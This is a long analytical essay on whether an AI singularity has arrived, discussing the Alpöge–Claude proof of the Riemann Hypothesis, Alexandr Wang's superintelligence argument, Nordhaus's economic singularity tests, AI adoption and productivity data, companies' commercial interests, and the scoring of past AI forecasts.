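Business Standard reports that Alpöge conceded his code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also apologised for joking that a written version ran to 250,000 pages, which many people had taken literally. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. According to Techno-Science (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, while the other has about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later.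 The original length was therefore a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's account of the ideas, written with help from three companies' AI tools, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called Alpöge's four-page announcement messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*.

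People have already worked through one related idea, a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne that Alpöge suggested in a footnote. The theorem is the counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis for finite number systems. Zhang (2026) wrote the argument out by hand in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* because the longer account online was AI-generated and "not well-polished". Mathematicians already had three other proofs of the theorem, but this one shows that an idea from the project can be rewritten as ordinary mathematics.

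The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. As of early December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, so Clay cannot award the prize before the end of 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

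### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). They built on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for counting the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Stepanov used derivatives to get the repeats, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

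Alpöge needed a substitute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits him with finding one, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Claude suggested the square root of X, where X is how far the argument counts. Alpöge's own wording doesn't make clear which of them thought of the chain first.

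After that, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that his timeline ends on 16 November with the entry "GRH", for the generalised Riemann hypothesis. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But admitting this about his own proof is unflattering, which makes his account more believable.

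### The other results of 2026

The Riemann proof was the most famous of many results that year, and their status varies a good deal:

| Month | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July | The Jacobian conjecture, about reversing certain polynomial formulas, is false | Several independent mathematicians verified it |
| August | More than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line | Lean version, and a second proof by a person |
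| August | The six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure" | Claimed in a paper that is hard to read |
| September | Fluids can break down under a smooth external force | Lean version; Clay called the prize problem "apparently settled" |
| October | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Three withdrawn within a day |
| October | A faster method for multiplying matrices | Independent mathematicians wrote up and extended it |
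| November | VP differs from VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem | Rival claims from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| November | Six papers by Google's agents | No outside expert had checked them by late November |

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge and Claude also produced the July result. A Stanford geometer complained to Quanta Magazine that the six-sphere paper was poorly written. The November entries, apart from the Riemann proof itself, come from Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026).

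The September result concerns another Clay problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can reach a point where its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Under Clay's official statement of the problem, proving a breakdown of this kind counts as a solution. But as Li and colleagues stress, the proof does not settle whether the same can happen without such a force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related results in September, and Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on forced breakdowns for years. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution.

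OpenAI's manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, and many, but not all, had Lean proofs. The company withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error was found, leaving 719. The number of manuscripts therefore doesn't show how many discoveries have been confirmed.

The matrix result matters more for claims about self-improvement, because much of the computation in neural networks is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two grids with n rows and n columns. The previous record was about n^2.37, and OpenAI's proof lowers it to n^2.25. For grids of 10,000 rows, going by the exponents alone, the new method would need about a third as many multiplications as the previous record. But the exponents leave out a constant factor, which was so large in earlier record-breaking methods that nobody used them in practice. Bauschard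 argues that AI is now producing knowledge that helps to build better AI. This result would support his argument if someone used it to speed up training.

### Wang's argument

As Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* and Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, report Wang's post, his reasoning comes to this:

1. The Riemann Hypothesis is harder than the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field.
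2. An AI system has now proved it.
3. A system intelligent enough for the harder task is intelligent enough for the easier ones.
4. So what AI still lacks elsewhere is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence.

He adds that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will be able to automate it.

#### Whether it was the hardest task

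Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that Wang says many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. The bomb also required factories and measurements, but Wang could fairly count these as experimentation. A bigger problem with his first premise is that a task can be hard for one solver and easy for another.

In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like this one partly because a solution probably needs new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Few people know two distant areas well, whereas a language model has trained on the literature of both. Early reviewers say the proof draws on a wide range of modern number theory. The August result on zeros may also have come from combining existing work. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) proved it again using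 the methods of two older papers, and asked whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude did.

This probably doesn't explain the whole achievement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that sceptics could dismiss earlier successes as famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. They can't easily say that about the Riemann Hypothesis, because for decades people had named it in advance as the warning sign.

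#### Whether a machine did it

Alpöge was unusually well prepared. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he said his dream was to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He also steered the project towards the setting where the proof worked.

Claude had much less guidance in the August project, where the people in charge offered little more than encouragement. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches. Claude was originally asked to prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic calls the partial result it produced an "unintended byproduct". Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself, and the November proof seems to have taken a different route. The contrast between the two projects suggests that Alpöge's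 guidance mattered, but the model may also have improved between August and November. Giving the November model the same problem several times without his guidance would help to separate the two effects.

More accurately, a person and a machine proved the hypothesis together. That weakens Wang's second premise but does not refute it, since nobody had proved the hypothesis alone in 167 years and Claude supplied steps that one of the best-prepared people alive could not fully follow. Alessandro Maria Masullo may yet show that one person could do it, but his 940-page draft proof, written without AI, is by his own account far from ready.

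#### Whether the ability carries over

Yann LeCun replied to Musk on 22 November that it is strange to speak of superintelligence when there are still no "level-5" cars, which could drive anywhere without human help (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

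One reader answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, but 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, a ten-thousandth of a billion. Another reader said that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and that it doesn't matter what counts as level 5. If those cars are safer than people on their own routes, LeCun's example understates the machines' ability, but driving anywhere still takes a more general ability. A third reader said LeCun sounded like the people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Failures do sometimes disappear quickly, but Musk claimed that superintelligence had already arrived.

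LeCun's reply works well against Musk, because a superintelligence should not fall behind teenagers at a task that needs as much perception and judgement as driving. It is weaker against Wang, who accepts that gaps remain. The comparison is also imperfect, because Claude and the software in a car are different systems, and the car has to react within a fraction of a second. But driving companies have plenty of data, so Wang can't easily blame a lack of know-how. The software seems instead to lack the ability to learn from little experience, which Chollet would call intelligence. If Wang attributes every failure to missing know-how or plumbing, then no failure could count against his conclusion.

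### What automatic checking changes

Suppose that an AI system finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of a thousand. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3 per cent,

and a perfect checker will pick out the successes. Now suppose that the work is a business plan or a historical theory, and that the reviewers accept every good answer but also 1 per cent of the bad ones. Of 5,000 attempts, about 5 are good and all of these pass, along with about 50 bad ones. Only one accepted answer in 11 is then good, although the system is exactly as able as before.

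Checking also helps with training, because a company can reward a model for each proof the kernel accepts without paying a mathematician to read it. So a system may become superhuman in mathematics partly because the feedback is so clear. This is the weakest point in Wang's third premise, since how easily somebody can check an attempt matters as well as how difficult the task is.

Wang's precedent fits this explanation. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 began to do very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and over the next two years AI became strong at coding and cybersecurity. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes his conclusion that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in those areas. But a computer can often check whether a program passes its tests or a break-in has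 worked. The precedent is good evidence about other work that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about work such as planning a wedding, which Understanding AI gives as an example of what models might still struggle with.

Yudkowsky draws a narrower and more plausible conclusion. He expects the methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that could lead to one.

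AI research only partly meets his condition, since results from small models may not hold for large ones and there is no quick test of which goals are worth pursuing. The Riemann proof is therefore some reason to expect faster progress on the measurable parts of AI research, but less reason to expect that AI will soon do all of it.

### Results that would strengthen Wang's case

Bauschard mentions two recent claims from fields that have nothing like Lean. A Stanford physicist, Chandrasekaran, posted a proposal about quantum gravity after months of work with GPT-6 Astra. A historian used the same model to name, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Either claim could be right, but an expert finding it convincing is much weaker evidence than Lean's kernel accepting a proof, because models are good at producing convincing text.

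The physics proposal would count for far more if it predicted something that existing theories do not and an experiment then confirmed it. The best evidence of who made the sketchbook would be a signed letter found later in an archive, but even then, one correct name might be luck. Historians could give a model and several specialists a hundred works whose makers are known only from unpublished records, and compare their answers. Doctors could run a similar test by having a model and a group of researchers each choose candidate treatments before the trials begin.

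In each case, the real-world result does not depend on how persuasive the model is. The testers would also have to report the failures and how much people had contributed. If models outdid the best specialists in several unrelated fields under these conditions, that would support Wang's third premise in a way that another theorem cannot. Some of these tests would take years, so the lack of such results at the end of 2026 is only weak evidence against him.

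## Signs in the economy and at work

An intelligence explosion should eventually show up outside the laboratories, in stages. First, investors who saw it coming would buy chips and data centres. Interest rates would also rise early, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Productivity, or output per hour of work, would grow faster only once ordinary firms were using the new systems, and explosive growth of the whole economy would come last. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that income growth should accelerate as Kurzweil's singularity approaches, though Kurzweil is reluctant to turn his ideas into a growth forecast.

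### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed using official statistics to check for an economic singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. His January 2017 manuscript gives the model and results in detail.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers and software), and technology rapidly improves the second:

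growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour.

"Effective" means adjusted for quality, and α is capital's share of income. How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and better computers eventually stop mattering, because production still needs people. If it is above 1, α approaches 1, the economy consists of information capital producing more information capital, and growth rises without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth rose past the top of the chart after about 70 years.

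| What Nordhaus examined | Pattern before a singularity | His result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | above 1 | ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | rising | negative, down since the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | rising towards 100% | positive, but a century away |
| Capital compared with output | rising ever faster | negative, slowly falling |
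| Information capital's share of all capital | rising towards 100% | positive, but over a century away |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss | large | negative |

Two tests were positive, three negative and one ambiguous, so he concluded that the singularity was not near. He also examined data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a slight share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Falling prices alone will therefore not make AI dominate the economy, although spending on information technology did rise as its prices fell.

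The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the six tests (productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share) and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the expected direction is unclear. Nordhaus expects the ratio to rise, but the Stanford economists think it would eventually fall as each unit of capital produced more. On 1 July 2026, two of their 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six showed neither. The economists saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

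The two strong results are weaker than they sound because the lab compares recent values with what would have been normal if each trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator that was already rising before 2019 can therefore be rated "strong" just because it kept rising. Both indicators with that rating, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had been rising for years. Output growth and productivity growth, which are closer to what Nordhaus means by a singularity, were both rated neutral.

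### One test with current figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, puts labour's share of business output at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Everything else, from profits to depreciation, comes to 47.0 per cent. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches 80 per cent, and he projected that the share would rise by 0.47 points a year. At that rate the wait is

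(80 − 47.0) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 70 years,

which points to about 2096. His own projection was 2100, give or take 20 years.

The decline may have sped up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had put labour's share at 53.8 per cent for the end of 2025. A fall of 0.8 points in three quarters would, if it continued at that rate, shorten the wait to about 31 years. But the bureau revised its data in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The decline also began decades before today's AI, and GDN Online attributes it to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation.

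A straight line also doesn't fit Nordhaus's own model. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. The ratio has to rise 4.5-fold, from 47/53 to 80/20, so effective capital per worker has to grow about 1,900-fold, or nearly 11 doublings. That takes 109 years if it doubles every decade and 11 years if it doubles every year. The test can show that the United States is not close to the threshold now, but the date of crossing it depends almost entirely on how fast capital improves in future, which we cannot infer from past income shares.

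A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, partly defended this kind of extrapolation. He argued that periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, so several slow decades are a reason to expect some more. He still thought there was a meaningful probability of a singularity fairly soon.

### Productivity

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the gains from AI were finally visible in American productivity. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Official statisticians had just cut their count of new jobs for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, which implied more output per worker. He thought firms that had been investing in AI were starting to benefit from it.

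The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.3 per cent, down from 3.2 per cent in 2024. Productivity rose 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Productivity is not accelerating, though Brynjolfsson may be right that AI has helped to end a weak period.

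### How many firms use AI

Part of the explanation is that most firms still don't use AI. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used it. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent said they had, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

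Counting firms also understates how many people work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, but 32 per cent when it weighted firms by their number of employees. Use by individuals is higher still. In a survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41 per cent of people said they used generative AI for work. Surveys differ on whether that share is still rising, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*.

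AI's effect on productivity depends on how much people use it, not just whether they use it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only 5.7 per cent of work hours involved generative AI in mid-2025. If each of those hours produced 25 per cent more than it would have without AI, output per hour across the economy would be about 1.4 per cent higher (0.057 × 25 ≈ 1.4). Spread over several years, a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

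### More code than software

AI has advanced further in programming than in any other occupation, so programming should show early what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar developers and compared their work before and after. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

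Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort. In the standard production formula with equal weights, even unlimited AI effort would then raise output by only 26 per cent unless people also did more.

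The estimate covers tools available before the paper appeared in May, and better agents may take over some of the human steps. App usage is also an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time to spend on their phones and much software never appears in an app store. But the gap between 180 and 30 per cent is a strong reason not to treat the amount of code AI writes as a measure of economic change.

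### Young workers and the Klarna effect

The clearest sign in employment is among workers at the start of their careers. According to Pulse 2.0's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use anonymised records from the payroll company ADP to track employment in occupations with different exposure to AI. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs is 19 per cent below that of their peers.

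A gap of 19 per cent is large, and it appears where we would expect if AI were doing the simpler tasks firms used to give beginners. But occupations that use AI more may also differ in other ways that affect hiring. Software firms, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut back on recruits partly for that reason. Total hours worked in American business rose by 0.2 per cent over the last year, so if AI is displacing young workers, it has not yet reduced the total amount of work.

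Marcus, by contrast, describes employers who boast of cutting staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. He calls this "the Klarna Effect", after the Swedish payments company. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that large employers are adding staff again, some because of AI's costs and limitations and others because they want people back after layoffs.

The rehiring is reasonable evidence that some managers overestimated what AI could do. It is weak evidence of how common the mistake was, because neither Marcus nor the passage he quotes gives a count of rehired workers to compare with the layoffs. Firms may also hire because business has improved. And a company can be wrong about automating customer service while AI research speeds up elsewhere, so rehiring is better evidence against general human-level ability than against an intelligence explosion.

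### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton offer an explanation for these modest numbers in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slower work of changing how organisations operate. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, however quickly the models improve. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

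In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of a very fast intelligence explosion. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger general AI existed, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. The remaining dispute is over whether such systems are coming soon, and whether their effects would still be delayed while people reorganised around them.

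Electricity may be a poor guide to the second of these because a sufficiently able AI system, unlike an electric motor, could plan its own introduction into a workplace and do a remote worker's job through the same email and software. But customers, regulators and courts would still need time to decide what to trust it with. Present data support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although the data cover only systems that everyone in this dispute regards as normal.

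### An explosion that the statistics miss

However, an intelligence explosion could happen inside AI companies before it showed up in economic data. Axios points out that even a rapid one could take far longer to transform daily life, because firms have to redesign their work and governments have to build expertise. A company that used its best models only to build better models would hardly affect measured output, apart from its spending on chips, buildings and power.

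Even a company that sold everything would take time to show up. Suppose that AI accounts for 1 per cent of the economy and its output doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent and relative prices stay the same:

| Year | Growth of the whole economy | AI's share at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 13% |
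| 5 | 14.7% | 23% |
| 6 | 24.2% | 36% |

The first year looks like an ordinary good year, and Nordhaus's threshold comes five years later. The rise would take longer if prices fell as AI improved and people spent little more on it, as happened with most of the categories Nordhaus studied.

Investment and interest rates should move earlier because they reflect expectations. Wachter and Wachter note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest roughly twice that in 2026. In their model, this spending makes sense if the firms are preparing for a possible boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending is evidence of what the firms expect, but they could be wrong. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed its rating of real interest rates from neutral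 to mild evidence between two editions of its tracker, but government borrowing can also raise rates.

Slow diffusion and a hidden explosion both predict flat productivity for now, so another year of ordinary growth would not separate them. Other observations could:

- Inside the companies, each generation of models would arrive faster or improve by more than the last if an explosion were under way. METR's evidence from Anthropic, where progress has roughly doubled in pace once, is the nearest thing to this so far.
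- Software releases would begin to rise in step with commits if AI were removing the human bottlenecks. If the gap stayed wide through several more generations of agents, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would gain support.
- Ordinary firms would put a much better model to full use within months if adoption depended mainly on ability. If they still took years, the delay would lie in the organisations.

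The two readings can also both be true, with models improving explosively while hospitals and banks change at their usual speed.

An economic singularity, in Nordhaus's sense, means growth above 20 per cent. American business output grew by 2.3 per cent over the last year, which refutes the claim that one has arrived. It does not refute a singularity inside a laboratory, which is defined by the pace of AI research. In July, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a call to prepare for a change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. Brynjolfsson helped to organise it, and in the same month his own lab's tracker showed no decisive evidence of such a change. The two positions are consistent if the statistics lag behind the change. But if AI companies claimed explosive progress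 for many years and sold the results freely with no effect on productivity, the statistics would start to be evidence against their claims.

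## How much past forecasts and commercial interests should count

Until official statistics can show whether a singularity has arrived, the public depends heavily on what AI companies report, and nearly everyone who has announced one sells AI. People can doubt them for that reason, or because earlier predictions of thinking machines failed, without understanding machine learning.

### What the claimants stand to gain

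Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the combined stakes of Dario Amodei and six co-founders at nearly $150 billion, so a 1 per cent rise in the share price is worth about $1.5 billion to them. The company also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). At that rate the commitments equal about 20 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs investors to believe that it will keep growing fast. Musk and Altman have similar interests, since Musk's SpaceX, which also makes AI, listed in June, and Wall Street is now watching for OpenAI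 to list.

IBTimes Australia notes that the Riemann announcement came in the week of Anthropic's listing, but the order of events makes the timing less suspicious. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, Anthropic set its share price on the 18th, and he announced the proof on the 20th. Anyone who wanted the proof to raise that price would have announced it before the sale. Some motive remained, because the banks handling the sale could still buy up to 147 million more shares, which would bring Anthropic another $12.2 billion. They had little reason to buy them unless the market price stayed above $83. But a commercial motive doesn't affect whether Lean's checkers accept a proof.

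### Whether the talk is marketing

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna see the idea of conscious machines as a tactic for promoting commercial AI products, Live Science reports. Jon Crowcroft makes a similar charge about the singularity, accusing Musk and people at OpenAI and Anthropic of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Warnings about AI may also serve commercial interests. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that awe at AI's power attracts funding, and that a slowdown could give some companies more time to increase profits before a stock market listing. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender objects that journalists believe both the insiders who boast about AI and those who warn about it, but ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

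This explains why people might make such claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true. In The Deep Dish's *AI doom*, a former believer who now finds AI doom silly complains that fellow sceptics rely on "Bulverisms", a word C. S. Lewis coined for explaining how opponents came to be wrong without first showing that they are.

A commercial interest in a claim makes a person's word weaker evidence for it. Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true. An independent expert would make it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that expert should raise the estimate to 47 per cent. A salesman would make it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false, so hearing it from him should raise the estimate only to 14 per cent. His interest makes his word nearly useless as evidence, but it is no reason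 to lower the estimate below the original 10 per cent.

People in the industry have also spoken and acted against their apparent interests. In September Amodei asked all AI companies to slow down, writing that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* reports that OpenAI said it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Alexandr Wang drew attention to a rival's success in his post about superintelligence. In the same post he urged the whole industry, including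 his employer, Meta, to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

If boasts and warnings both count as marketing, nothing an AI company says can count against the theory that its claims are marketing. Actions that involve a sacrifice are a better test. A company that holds back a model gives up sales, and an employee who resigns gives up a job. Such actions suggest that at least some insiders believe what they say.

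Sincere people can still be wrong. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus says Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting. Coxon said the companies were "racing straight to" self-improving superintelligence, Amodei wanted more time before models became critically capable, and Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". All three were warning about the near future, so their statements do not support Musk's and Altman's claim that the singularity is already here.

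### Failed predictions on both sides

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That year Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Musk promised AGI by 2025, as Marcus points out, and had been talking about the singularity since at least 2017.

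Sceptics have also made bad forecasts, and Alexander collects several in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, but the psychologist Steven Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI systems then could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

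Alexander, Pinker's opponent, chose the examples. Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement also had no deadline, which makes it harder to score than "AGI by 2025". Either side can collect the other's mistakes this way without showing who is more often right.

The writer Freddie deBoer would ignore predictions altogether. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he says he will take extreme claims seriously only when somebody can show him what AI is doing now, although his wager is itself a prediction about the next three years. His rule is right for Musk's and Altman's claims, which are about the present, but it would be a bad rule for a government, which has to prepare for events before they happen.

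### Forecasts with scores

A fairer comparison uses forecasts that people wrote down in advance and somebody later scored, including the failures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. This is how likely the two groups had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

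| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were closely related, since faster progress in language models would raise every score, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. Multiplying their probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four results only if they were unrelated. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that an earlier group of forecasters also underestimated progress, though the two main tests were again MATH and MMLU.

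The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

The institute now runs a regular panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof came about 14 years before that deadline. It does not refute the forecast, because the median expert thought such a result more likely than not, but most of the panel probably expected it to take longer.

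In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. However, the set had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

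The panel's forecast of time horizons is more informative. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same experts put AGI at 2050 and the superforecasters at 2047, if it comes before 2100. Underestimating this year's horizon does not prove that 2050 is too late. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

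Enthusiasts' short-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five tests, somewhat high on one and too low on two. They also underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem when only about 0.6 per cent did.

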